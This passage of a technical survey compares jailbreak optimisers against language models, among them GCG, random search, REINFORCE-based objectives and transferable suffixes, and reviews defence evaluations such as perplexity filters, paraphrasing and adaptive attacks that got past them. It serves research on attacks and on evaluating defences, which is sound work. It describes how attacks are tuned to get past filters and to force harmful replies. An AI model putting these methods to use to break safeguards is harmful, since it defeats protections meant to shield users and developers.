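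PAL measures 128 candidates per step and RAL only 32, so RAL takes many more steps with the same compute. If a whole run uses the compute of about 257,500 forward passes and a gradient uses as much as three, PAL gets roughly 2,000 steps and RAL roughly 8,000, ignoring other overheads. RAL chooses each swap from a smaller sample but makes four times as many choices. These results don't show whether that helped or hurt it. Running RAL with 128 candidates, or PAL with 32, on the same total compute would test this.

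The same problem makes the tie between GCG and RAL hard to interpret. GCG measures 512 candidates per step, so it gets only about 500 steps. PAL and MAC use smaller batches, and both ranked above GCG. Perhaps GCG's gradient is useful but its batch is too large. This is only a guess, because PAL and MAC also differ from GCG in other ways.

The other weakness is statistical. The threshold comes from the formula

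CD = q √( k(k + 1) / 6N )

where k is the number of optimisers, N is the number of separate tests and q is about 3.35 for 14 optimisers at the 5% level. Ben-Tov and Sharif used N = 180, which is four models times 15 instructions times three seeds. The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but three runs with the same instruction on the same model are not. If PAL happens to suit an instruction, it will tend to do well on all three seeds.

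Counting each pair of model and instruction once gives N = 60 and a threshold of 2.56, so PAL's lead of about two places over RAL and GCG would no longer be significant. The lead could still be real. Averaging the three seeds before ranking would remove some of the random variation and might spread the optimisers further apart. But the benchmark is only moderate evidence that the gradient helps, and it doesn't show how much.

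### Random search

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested two other methods that replace tokens at random. One, usually called random search, first changes blocks of four neighbouring tokens and later changes smaller blocks. It measures 128 candidates per step and starts again with a new suffix if it goes 50 steps without improving. The other, QCG, changes one token in each of 1,024 candidates and keeps the 128 best suffixes found so far.

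Both ranked below RAL, although all three choose their tokens without a gradient, so how a search organises its guesses also matters. Random search became known in 2024 for results that used a long hand-written prompt around the suffix, and the benchmark left that prompt out.

GCG requires the model's weights, but RAL requires only the loss. These results suggest that an attacker without the weights could do about as well as one running GCG if they could see the probability the model gave to each token of the target prefix. A chat service that returns only text doesn't reveal those probabilities.

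Some services do reveal enough for an attacker to compute the loss exactly. An embedding model turns a passage of text into a vector, which a search engine compares with the vector for a query, so the attacker only needs to send text to the model and get the vector back. Ben-Tov and Sharif used random search to write ten passages meant to come up in searches about Harry Potter, against an OpenAI embedding model whose weights are secret. They optimised the passages on 61 queries, added them to about eight million others, and tested them on 62 new queries. For an open model, they used a gradient-based optimiser instead. On both models, at least one of the ten passages appeared in the top ten results for 72% to 76% of the new queries. The models differ, so this isn't a fair comparison of the optimisers, but random search clearly succeeded without a gradient.

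### Long jumps and mixed scores

One reason the gradient is such a poor guide is that replacing one token with another is a large jump. ARCA averages several gradients to try to allow for this. In the TROPT benchmark, it averaged 32 per step, which added nearly a fifth to the compute needed to measure 512 candidates, and it still wasn't among the top two methods.

Xu and colleagues point to a second problem, which makes the first one worse. Write Δ for the jump from the old embedding to the new one, and θ for the angle between the jump and the direction in which the loss falls fastest. The score that GCG uses to rank tokens is then

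−g · Δ = ‖g‖ ‖Δ‖ cos θ

The score is higher for jumps that are longer or in a better direction, so a distant token in a mediocre direction can outrank a nearby token in an almost perfect one.

Their theoretical analysis assumes a limit on how sharply the loss can curve:

L(e + Δ) ≤ L(e) + g · Δ + (K/2)‖Δ‖²

The larger K is, the more the loss may curve. Putting the two formulas together shows that a jump is certain to lower the loss if

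‖Δ‖ < 2‖g‖ cos θ / K

So a jump in a good direction can safely be longer, but there is always a limit. The table applies this to the earlier example in which HotFlip's estimate picked the worst of three tokens. The current embedding is (0, 0), g is (1, −2) and K is 3.

| New embedding | GCG's score | cos θ | Length of jump | Longest safe jump | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
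| (0, 2) | 4 | 0.89 | 2 | 1.33 | 2 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 1.41 | −0.75 |

GCG's score ranks (0, 2) first because it is the longest jump. Ranking by cos θ instead favors (−0.5, 0.5), the only token that lowers the loss.

TAO-Attack uses this idea in two stages. At each position it keeps the 256 tokens with the highest cos θ. It then draws candidates from this list with probabilities that grow with GCG's usual score:

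P(token) ∝ exp( −g · Δ / γ )

where the temperature γ is 0.5. As in GCG, the attack measures the true loss of each candidate and keeps the best one.

The second stage brings back some of the original problem. If the shortlist in the example had two places, (0, 2) would be on it, and the attack would draw it more than 99% of the time because of its higher score. The method avoids a bad long jump only if the token's direction is poor enough to keep it off the shortlist. Otherwise the method depends on the exact measurement, as GCG does.

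Xu and colleagues tested the change on Llama-2, with up to 1,000 steps per request. Ordinary GCG succeeded on 55% of requests and took 702 steps on average. GCG with the same kind of weighted drawing but no direction filter also succeeded on 55%, in an average of 687 steps. Adding the filter raised success to 65% and cut the average to 620 steps, so the improvement evidently didn't come from the weighted drawing alone. But every success rate in this comparison is a multiple of 5%, which would fit a test of 20 requests. In that case, the filter added two successes.

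Changing the loss helped far more. Dropping the template that all three versions had used and penalising refusals after the target prefix raised success from 65% to 100% and reduced the average number of steps to 261. Poor token ranking was therefore not GCG's main limitation on this test.

### Predicted gradients

If GCG can manage with a rough gradient, perhaps nobody needs to compute an exact one. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* replaces the backward pass with a linear formula:

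ĝ = Ah + b

h is the vector from one of the model's middle layers, and ĝ is the predicted gradient at the input. Computing h takes only part of a forward pass. The attacker works out A and b beforehand from prompts whose true gradients are known, and must repeat this for a different model, goal or type of prompt. The paper proves that a formula of this kind gives the best possible prediction in an idealised, infinitely wide network, under further assumptions that real language models don't meet.

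The tests on embedding attacks show what happens when a search depends completely on its gradient. These are the success rates for Qwen3-4B on requests from HarmBench:

| Number of steps | Computed gradient | Predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 16.5% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 32.4% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 35.6% | 3.9% |

With a single step, the predicted gradient halved the success rate but let the attack process about 60 prompts per second instead of five, so successful attacks per second rose more than sixfold. With more steps, the computed gradient did much better, but the predicted one didn't improve. One likely reason is that each step moves the embeddings further from the ordinary prompts used to fit the formula, which makes the predictions worse.

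GCG should tolerate such errors better. A bad gradient fills GCG's shortlist with less useful tokens, but GCG still measures their losses and picks the best. RAL is the extreme case, since its "gradient" contains no information. Predicting the gradient would also save little time, because the backward pass is a small part of a GCG step. Prediction makes more sense for attacks that spend most of their time on gradients.

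### An AI agent looks for better optimisers

People designed all the optimisers above, often by changing one or two details of an earlier method. *Claudini*, a March 2026 paper that Ben-Tov and Sharif cite as parallel work, instead used an AI agent to search for new attack algorithms. The paper describes the algorithms the agent found as state of the art.

This kind of work suits an agent, because there are probably many other small variants worth trying. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest TROPT for such searches, because an agent can write a new optimiser as a single file and immediately test it on several models. But when many variants are tried, the best one's score will always be partly due to luck, so the final comparison has to use requests and models that were not used in the search.

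## Why low loss is not the same as a successful attack, 2024 to 2026

An image classifier gives one label from a short list, and an attack's loss depends directly on the probability of that label. A chat model's reply is a sequence of tokens sampled one at a time, and a huge number of different replies would count as harmful. The attacker wants their total probability to be high, but nobody can list them all, and gradients can't be backpropagated through the sampling of a token. The discreteness of text therefore causes a problem for the output as well as the input. Most attacks avoid this problem by optimising the probability of a target prefix.

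### Two ways the target prefix misleads

Write q for the probability that the model begins with the target prefix. The probability of a harmful reply is then

P(harmful) = q · P(harmful | prefix) + (1 − q) · P(harmful | any other opening)

The attack's loss is −log q. It does not include the other two probabilities, although the suffix also affects them. The table compares two invented suffixes.

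| | Suffix A | Suffix B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the target prefix | 60% | 1% |
| Loss | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| Harmful after the prefix | 5% | 90% |
| Harmful after another opening | 1% | 70% |
| Harmful overall | 3% | 70% |

An optimiser that uses only the loss would choose A.

A model can begin with the target prefix and still give a harmless reply, or it can comply in different words. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* gives an example of each. On Gemma 1.1 7B, GCG found a suffix that gave the target prefix a probability of over 60%, but the model went on to write a harmless reply. In an attack on Llama 3, the model's most probable reply became harmful at step 17 of the search without using the target prefix, and the loss on that prefix then went up again.

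A jailbreak that minimises the prefix loss could fail even with a perfect optimiser, because no value of that loss guarantees a harmful reply. In attacks on image classifiers, a high enough loss does guarantee that the classifier is wrong.

The loss is still informative when the target stays the same. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison of 14 optimisers, those that reached a lower loss were generally more successful. An optimiser's rank by loss correlated even more strongly (−0.96) with how well the replies matched the target text, which is what the loss measures. But these correlations compare whole optimisers, some of which barely worked, so they don't show that loss can be used to identify the better of two good suffixes.

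### Scoring whole replies

The REINFORCE paper replaces the fixed prefix with replies that the model actually gives. A second language model, the judge, reads the original request and a reply y and answers whether the reply is harmful. The reply's score is

R(y) = p_yes / (p_yes + p_other)

where p_yes is the probability that the judge answers "yes" and p_other is the probability of its most likely other answer. The attack looks for the prompt x with the highest expected score:

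J(x) = Σ_y P(y | x) R(y)

If the judge's scores are accurate probabilities, J(x) is the probability of a harmful reply, which is what the attacker wanted all along.

The sum covers every possible reply, so nobody can compute it. REINFORCE, a 1992 method from reinforcement learning, estimates its gradient from samples. It uses the fact that the gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P:

∇J(x) = Σ_y P(y | x) R(y) ∇log P(y | x) = E_y[ R(y) ∇log P(y | x) ]

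The last expression is an average over replies sampled from the model. For any one reply, an ordinary backward pass gives the gradient of log P(y | x), just as it does for the log-probability of a target prefix. Neither the sampling nor the judge needs to be differentiable.

An average over a few samples is noisy. To reduce the noise, the attack subtracts from each reply's score the average score of the other replies. With K replies, and leaving out a constant factor, the estimate is

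∇J(x) ≈ Σᵢ (Rᵢ − bᵢ) ∇log P(yᵢ | x)

where bᵢ is the average score of the other K − 1 replies. Here is the calculation for three replies with invented scores.

| Score | Average of the other two | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | +0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | −0.45 |

The step makes the first reply more probable and the other two less probable. If all three were refusals with a score of 0, every weight would be 0 and the search would have no direction. The researchers therefore add a small constant to the baseline, which pushes the model away from its current replies when they are all harmless.

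The usual attack is a special case of this one, in which the only "sample" is the target prefix and its score is always 1.

### What the new objective changed

At the start of an attack on an aligned model, nearly every sampled reply is a refusal, so sampling alone would provide very little useful signal. The researchers therefore use up to four replies: the target prefix with a continuation, the model's most probable reply, one random reply, and a harmful reply from earlier in the search, if one has been found. They also give the prefix a score of at least 0.5, regardless of the judge's score. These choices bias the estimate, so the attack no longer follows the exact gradient of J, and it still relies on the prefix to get started.

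They ran GCG and PGD on the 200 standard requests from HarmBench, with both the fixed-prefix objective and the REINFORCE objective. Each cell gives the success rate for the fixed prefix first and for REINFORCE second.

| Model | GCG | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% → 88% | 56% → 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% → 87% | 54% → 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% → 56% | 17% → 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% → 73% | 57% → 69% |
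| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% → 95% | 87% → 94% |

The average gain is 25 points for GCG and 16 for PGD. The GCG figures may be too high, because the same judge guided the search and graded the final replies, and such a search can find replies that the judge misclassifies as harmful. PGD used a different, smaller judge during the search and still gained on every model, so the improvement can't all come from exploiting one judge's mistakes. However, both judges belong to HarmBench and may share some mistakes.

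With generating and scoring replies, each step takes about 9 times as long for GCG and 33 times as long for PGD. To check whether the extra computation explained the gains, the researchers ran ordinary GCG for 5,000 steps instead of 500 on 50 of the requests. On Llama 3, the REINFORCE attacks still performed better for most running times.

Sampling itself contributed little. On Llama 3, GCG with only the target prefix succeeded on 35% of requests, and adding a random reply brought this to 36%. Extending the prefix to a longer reply gave 34%. Adding an earlier harmful reply then raised the rate to 56%, and adding the most probable reply raised it to 73%. The search seems to benefit most from keeping a harmful reply once the model has produced one, and from measuring what the model would most likely write.

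The objective also mattered more than the gradient. GCG with random swaps did much better than ordinary GCG if it used the REINFORCE objective to choose among the candidates. Shortlisting swaps with the gradient of the old prefix loss also worked well, as long as the final choice was based on the REINFORCE objective. This agrees with the finding that GCG's effectiveness comes mostly from evaluating candidates.

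The paper's headline result is a rise in success rate from 2% to 50% on a version of Llama 3 with a defence called circuit breakers. The 50% covers only requests on which an attack on the undefended model had already worked, and the new attack used the harmful replies from those successes as targets in place of the usual prefix. With the usual prefix, the new attack succeeded on 23% of all 200 requests. Attacks using the ordinary loss succeeded 14% of the time on the defended model when the target was a prefix chosen to suit the model, so the choice of target caused part of the original failure.

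### The target or the form of the loss

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested changes to the target and the loss one at a time, starting from an ordinary suffix attack on Gemma-3-12B with MAC as the optimiser. Each variant produced 45 suffixes, from 15 harmful requests and three random seeds. To measure how well the suffixes worked on requests not used in the search, they added each one to 100 other harmful requests and scored the replies with a trained model called StrongREJECT.

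Changing the form of the loss gave modest gains at best. The variants included a loss that ignores target tokens that are already probable enough and one that adds a term for the model's attention to the suffix.

Replacing the stock "Sure, here is" target with a reply from a copy of Gemma modified to stop refusing roughly doubled the median score. A likely reason is that Gemma may rarely write the stock opening, even when it complies. The suffix then has to force an unnatural phrase, and the optimization spent on that doesn't make Gemma any more likely to comply.

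The form of the loss sometimes matters. When Ben-Tov and Sharif optimised each suffix on ten requests at once, some losses that had previously made almost no difference gave large gains. Xu and colleagues had also found that a penalty on refusals helped a lot on Llama-2, although they dropped a template at the same time. The comparison of targets and losses covers only one model.

The highest scores came from placing the request inside a long handwritten template, taken from the 2024 work that made random search well known. All the suffixes optimised inside this template scored above 75%, but the template with no optimised suffix scored 82%, compared with 2% for the bare requests. Nearly all of the success therefore came from the handwritten text, and the search added almost nothing. Reporting only the final score would have made the optimiser appear responsible for that success.

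### Transfer to other models

When an attacker optimises a suffix on one model to use it on another, the loss on the first model is an even less direct measure of success on the second. In the original GCG experiments, success on commercial models began to drop halfway through the search, while the loss was still falling.

The usual loss for a universal suffix is an average over several requests, which can hide failures. Suppose one suffix has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 6 on five requests, and another has a loss of 1.5 on each. The first has the lower average, 1.28 against 1.5. But if the model complies whenever the loss is below 2, the second suffix works on all five requests and the first on only four. Reducing the first suffix's four low losses from just under 2 to 0.1 lowers its average but adds no successes.

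*Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing the final suffix. The study used Llama-2-7B-Chat as the source model, optimised suffixes on 20 HarmBench requests and tested them on the benchmark's 200 standard ones. Its method divides 500 GCG steps among several runs instead of using them all in one. It makes ten runs of 30 steps, continues four of the resulting suffixes for 50 steps each, and picks one of the 14 suffixes this produces.

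Their selection rule first keeps the suffixes whose loss is below a threshold on the most requests, with a small tolerance. It then ranks these by a combination of the average loss over all requests and the average loss over the hardest ones. The last two columns of the table come from the same kind of search and differ only in how the final suffix was chosen.

| Tested on | One long GCG run | Short runs, lowest average loss | Short runs, broader rule |
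|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (source) | 43.7% | 55.0% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 72.2% | 75.7% | 86.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 73.8% | 71.5% | 75.0% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 49.8% | 51.0% | 82.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 5.8% | 6.0% | 7.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 79.0% | 85.0% | 93.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 44.8% | 50.2% | 56.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 43.3% | 54.3% | 80.5% |

On average over the seven target models, the suffix with the lowest average loss succeeded on 57.0% of requests, and the suffix chosen by the broader rule succeeded on 69.7%. The gap was wider on Llama-2, the source model on which the attack had computed the loss. The broader rule uses only losses on the source model, so those losses do contain information about which suffix will work, but averaging them discards some of it.

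Loosening the target also helped. GJO, an earlier variant of GCG in the same study, removes some of the requirements on the exact form of the reply. Without the new search, it averaged 59.1% on the target models, compared with 52.5% for GCG.

Transfer remains very uneven. Gemma-7B resisted nearly all the GCG suffixes, regardless of how Xiao and colleagues chose them, while Mistral complied with most requests. The high success rates are hard to interpret because the comparison doesn't include the same requests without a suffix. A model that already answers many harmful requests will seem easy to attack by transfer. This may be why plain GCG did better on Mistral, Vicuna and Qwen2 than on the model it was optimised for.

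The 43.3% on GPT-3.5 is close to the 47.4% that the best single short suffix achieved in 2023, but the two tests used different versions of GPT-3.5, source models and requests. The Gemini result is more informative about later systems because it shows that suffixes from a 2023 open model still worked on a small commercial model from 2025. Neither model is close to the strongest ones of late 2026, which have had several more generations of safety training and filters. The results from Xiao and colleagues don't show how often such suffixes would work on those newer models.

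### What counts as a success

All these rates also depend on who or what decides whether an attack has worked. Keyword matching, the method that takes the least compute, counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a success. A judge that assesses the whole reply often reaches a different verdict.

| The model's reply | Keyword matching | Careful judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees, then changes the subject | Success | Failure |
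| Repeats "Sure" over and over | Success | Failure |
| Apologises, then answers in full | Failure | Success |

The first two errors are especially likely with attacks that optimise for a target prefix. Such an attack pushes the model to open with agreement, which makes a stock refusal phrase less likely whether or not an answer follows. Keyword matching therefore tends to pass replies that already score well on the loss. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* also reports the third kind of reply among its successful attacks, with some models refusing in the first sentences and giving the answer later.

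Reported success rates for GCG on single requests to Llama-2 range from 13.5%, when two model judges had to agree, to 69%, when success was measured by keyword matching. The studies also used different requests and amounts of computation, so the difference in scoring explains only part of this range.

The measured success rate also depends on how much of the reply the judge reads. On Llama 3, GCG with the fixed prefix succeeded on 29% of requests when the judge read the first 128 tokens and on 35% when it read 512. With the REINFORCE objective, the figures were 66% and 73%. A longer reply gives the model more room to answer the request, but the extra text isn't always more harmful. The model with circuit breakers often began to stutter late in its replies, and a judge may label such a reply harmful even if it is unusable.

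Judges also measure different things. HarmBench's classifier gives a yes or no, so its success rate is the share of requests marked yes. StrongREJECT gives each reply a score, and Ben-Tov and Sharif average the scores. Their average of 82% for the handwritten template could mean full answers to 82 requests out of 100 or weaker answers to nearly all of them.

Finally, most of these tests judge one reply per request, often the one the model produces by always taking the most probable token. Suppose this reply is a refusal, but 30% of randomly sampled replies are harmful. The attack then scores 0% on the usual test and 30% on a test that averages over samples. If one harmful reply in eight attempts counts as a success, as it did for PaLM 2 in the original GCG experiments, the attack succeeds 94% of the time.

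## Testing defences with weak text optimisers, 2023 to 2026

Developers need strong attacks to test their defences. For image classifiers, the usual choice is PGD, because it takes little computation and works well in many cases, according to *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). PGD alone was often too weak a test. The paper combined two improved versions of it with two other attacks, and in all but two cases this combination reduced a defended model's accuracy below the figure its developers had reported.

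No text optimiser has become a standard test in this way. GCG comes closest, but it takes far more computation and often fails on models that other attacks can break. When it fails against a defence, the result alone doesn't show whether the defence is strong or GCG is weak.

### The perplexity filter

In September 2023, two months after GCG appeared, Jain and colleagues tested it against several simple defences adapted from image research. One of these uses the fact that GCG's suffixes are gibberish, to which a language model gives a very low probability. A prompt of n tokens passes the filter if

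−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) < T

The left side is the logarithm of the prompt's perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts the tokens on average. T is a threshold.

A filter that averages negative log probability over the whole prompt can miss an adversarial suffix if the rest of the prompt is long. Suppose that each ordinary token has a probability of 1 in 20 and each suffix token 1 in 100,000. Their negative logarithms are about 3 and 11.5. A prompt with 20 tokens of each kind averages 7.3, but one with 180 ordinary tokens and 20 suffix tokens averages only 3.9, which is close to normal text. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a windowed filter, which splits the prompt into chunks of ten tokens and blocks it if any chunk is too improbable.

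The threshold was set so that every AdvBench request without a suffix would pass. On five open models, the windowed filter caught all the GCG prompts, but the basic filter missed 1% of them on one model.

These suffixes came from a search that ignored the filter. For an adaptive attack, Jain and colleagues added the perplexity to GCG's loss:

(1 − α) · L_target + α · L_perplexity

GCG couldn't lower both terms of the combined loss together. With α = 0.1, nearly all the suffixes passed the basic filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. With larger values of α, the attack did worse than sending the harmful requests with no suffix. Jain and colleagues would have expected an optimiser working on images to handle such a loss easily.

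The adaptive attack was probably far from the best possible. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the success rate from 32% to 52%, and the share of suffixes that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. If success and passing were independent, the share that do both would triple, from 5% to 17%.

The filters also blocked harmless instructions, an average of 6% for the basic filter and 9% for the windowed one. Jain and colleagues thought these rates were too high for a service to reject flagged prompts outright, but thought it could use the filter to pick out prompts for further checks.

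### Paraphrasing and retokenisation

Two other defences change the model's input. In paraphrasing, a second language model (here ChatGPT) rewrites the prompt, which should preserve the meaning of a normal request but not the exact tokens of an adversarial suffix. Retokenisation randomly splits the same text into smaller tokens, for example "studying" into "study" and "ing". Models can usually still read the result, but the change may disrupt a suffix that depends on particular tokens.

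| Model | No suffix | GCG suffix | Suffix with paraphrasing | Suffix with retokenisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% | 52% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% | 52% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect, but it lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by roughly 10% to 15%. Retokenisation reduced the suffix's effect less, and in that test it raised Vicuna's rate of compliance with harmful requests that had no suffix from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to refuse only normally tokenised requests.

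In one test, GCG used the paraphraser's weights to make the paraphraser return a ten-token adversarial string unchanged. Paraphrasing may therefore protect a service mainly because outsiders don't have those weights.

### Protection or a weak test

Jain and colleagues argued that the discreteness of text might give its defences an advantage that image defences lacked. They proposed limiting the attacker's number of model evaluations instead of the norm of the perturbation. A larger norm limit gives an image attack more options without requiring more computation, whereas a longer suffix enlarges the search for a text attack, which may then do worse with a fixed amount of computation. A defence that makes the search much longer is therefore useful even if it isn't perfect. They added that better optimisers might soon remove this advantage, or might never appear.

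On the other reading, a defence that survives GCG has only passed a weak test. Schwinn and colleagues warned in October 2023 that text research was about to repeat the mistakes of image research, where later tests had found most new defences flawed. As an example, they bypassed a recent defence with a mathematical guarantee by dropping one of its assumptions about the attacker.

The best-known case from image research is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Those seven made the gradient useless to an attacker, for instance by adding a step with no derivative, but adversarial images still existed. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

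For a preprocessing step h that changes an image only slightly, Athalye and colleagues ran h normally in the forward pass and treated it as if it did nothing in the backward pass:

∇ₓ f(h(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at h(x)

PEZ does the same with text, where h moves each vector to the nearest token. But that move is often large, so the approximation is much less reliable than it is for images. Text researchers still lack a good way around the missing derivative like the one image researchers had.

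Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an attack is failing because of poor gradients. Most of these signs appear in attacks on text even when the model has no added defence.

| Warning sign in image research | Similar result on text |
|---|---|
| Attacks without gradients do better than attacks with them | A search with random swaps did as well as GCG in the 2026 comparison |
| Random sampling finds solutions that the gradient attack misses | ARCA and GBDA missed most of the solutions in the brute-force test |
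| Success stays below 100% with no limit on the changes | GCG may use any tokens, but failed on 44% of single requests to Llama-2 |
| A larger budget doesn't raise success | Longer suffixes lowered GCG's success on OpenChat-3.5 |

The third sign is weaker evidence for text. An image attacker with no limit on the perturbation can replace the whole picture, but nobody knows whether every request has a suffix that works. An evaluator who sees these signs while testing a text defence can't conclude that the defence is hiding its gradients, because the attack would probably produce them even if it weren't.

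The absence of these signs doesn't prove that a defence is robust either. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers had begun to treat the checklist as a sufficient test, although some defences obfuscate gradients without showing any of the signs on it.

### Comparing attacks by computation

A year after the first filter tests, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, tested attacks against a similar filter and counted the arithmetic operations each one used. Counting steps would be misleading, because a GCG step takes far more computation than a PGD step. The ranking of attacks can also depend on how much compute the attacker has. An attack that quickly reaches a 30% success rate and stays there is the better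 choice for someone with little compute, even if another eventually reaches 80%.

Their filter doesn't use a neural network. It estimates the probability of each token from the one before it, using counts from a trillion tokens of text:

p(b | a) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times a appears)

The filter adds 1 to each pair's count so that unseen pairs don't get a probability of zero. It then computes the perplexity of every run of eight tokens, using a threshold that lets through 99.9% of ordinary text. Looking up counts takes almost no computation, and the same filter works for every model.

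Boreiko and colleagues adapted five attacks to the filter and ran them on ten models, all with a system prompt that told the model to be safe. The filter stopped nearly all the unadapted suffixes from GCG and random search. After adaptation, GCG succeeded on 24% of requests on average, compared with 28% without the filter, and random search inside a handwritten template succeeded on 82%, compared with 89%. Both did better than the three attacks designed to write readable prompts, though GCG was only slightly ahead of one of them. Boreiko and colleagues concluded that the low success rates Jain and colleagues had reported created a false sense of security.

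They also compared their filter with the windowed filter from 2023, using random search on 50 requests to Llama-2.

| Filter | Success rate | Median operations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Counts of token pairs | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Language model, windowed | 62% | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ |

The two filters gave the same protection, but the attack needed more than four times as much computation against the language-model filter, because the attacker had to run the model to check candidates. An evaluator who stopped at 10¹⁷ operations would probably have overestimated that filter's robustness. Even 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations is slightly less than Ben-Tov and Sharif's estimate for one ordinary GCG run.

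The filters provided some protection, reducing attack success from 90% to 62%. A stricter threshold, which lets through 95% of ordinary text, kept random search's success rate to around 25% on Llama-2. But stricter filters block more legitimate users. When Boreiko and colleagues translated the test requests, the original threshold already rejected 29% of them in German and 69% in Finnish.

The choice of attack also changed which models looked safest. These are the success rates of the adapted attacks:

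| Model | GCG | Random search with template |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 96% |
| Gemma 7B | 14% | 45% |

Meta's models appeared safer with each generation when tested with GCG, but less safe when tested with random search. The handwritten template may explain much of this difference, because newer models may be better at following long instructions, and on Gemma-3 the template worked about as well without an optimised suffix. Counting operations also leaves out the human effort of writing the template. Still, a developer who tested only with GCG would have drawn the wrong conclusion about Llama 3.1.

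Rando and colleagues similarly think that newer models may be harder to attack in typical cases, but that their worst-case robustness has barely improved. They describe discrete optimisation as "close to random search" and note that people still find stronger attacks than optimisers do. For scientific work, they recommend narrower problems with exact definitions. For example, a limit on the length of an adversarial prefix could serve the same purpose as norm limits did for images.

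### Twelve defences and one use of GCG

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which they tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the papers that introduced them had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

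The researchers used GCG on only one of the 12 defences. They call gradient methods "brittle" because of the step that turns continuous values back into tokens, and they generally recommend attacks that work on text directly. They made this judgement before testing, since they chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence. GCG succeeded where they used it, but the study doesn't show how well it would have worked on the other 11.

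The results suggest that surviving a standard GCG run is weak evidence of robustness, but they don't show that every text defence must fail. Nasr and colleagues found their automated attacks less reliable than PGD is on images, and human testers succeeded in cases where automated search did not.

### What a failed attack shows

How much an evaluator can learn from a failed attack depends on how often the attack finds a weakness that exists. Call this rate r. If the evaluator starts out 90% sure that a defence has a weakness, the probability after a failed attack is

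0.9(1 − r) / (0.9(1 − r) + 0.1)

| Attack finds an existing weakness | Probability of a weakness after it fails |
|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 8% |
| 50% of the time | 82% |
| 10% of the time | 89% |

A failed attack is strong evidence for the defence in the top row and almost no evidence in the bottom row. ARCA's rate in the brute-force test was about 11%, close to the bottom row. GCG's rate is unknown, and r would vary with the model and the defence.

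An evaluator can at least run the same attack on the model without the defence. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the defended model is not evidence that the defence works. If it succeeds only on the undefended model, the defence may be strong, or it may block only that version of the attack, as the perplexity filters did with GCG that had not been adapted to them.

The final loss can also help explain why an attack failed. A high loss suggests that the search failed, while a low loss with harmless replies suggests that the target was poorly chosen. In tests by Boreiko and colleagues, for example, Gemma 7B often refused immediately after writing the target prefix.

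A failed gradient attack shows that one optimiser, adapted in a particular way, found no working suffix for certain requests within a stated number of operations. This is not enough evidence to call the defence robust. As Nasr and colleagues put it, the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

Researchers disagree about whether making an attack take more computation counts as protection. Jain and colleagues valued defences that do this, and asked whether anyone could prove a minimum amount of computation needed to break a given defence. Nasr and colleagues replied that defences a GPU cluster can break in 24 hours aren't secure in the way that encryption is, since breaking good encryption takes more computation than anyone has. An attacker who finds a universal suffix also needs to run the search only once.

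Without a proven minimum, the measured number of operations is only what the best known attack needs, and a better attack can lower it. The AI agent in *Claudini* (2026) started from existing attacks and their results, then repeatedly wrote and tested new ones. The final tests used target texts, and in some cases models, that the agent hadn't seen during development. A defence that withstood the optimisers of 2023 would therefore need retesting with the newer ones.
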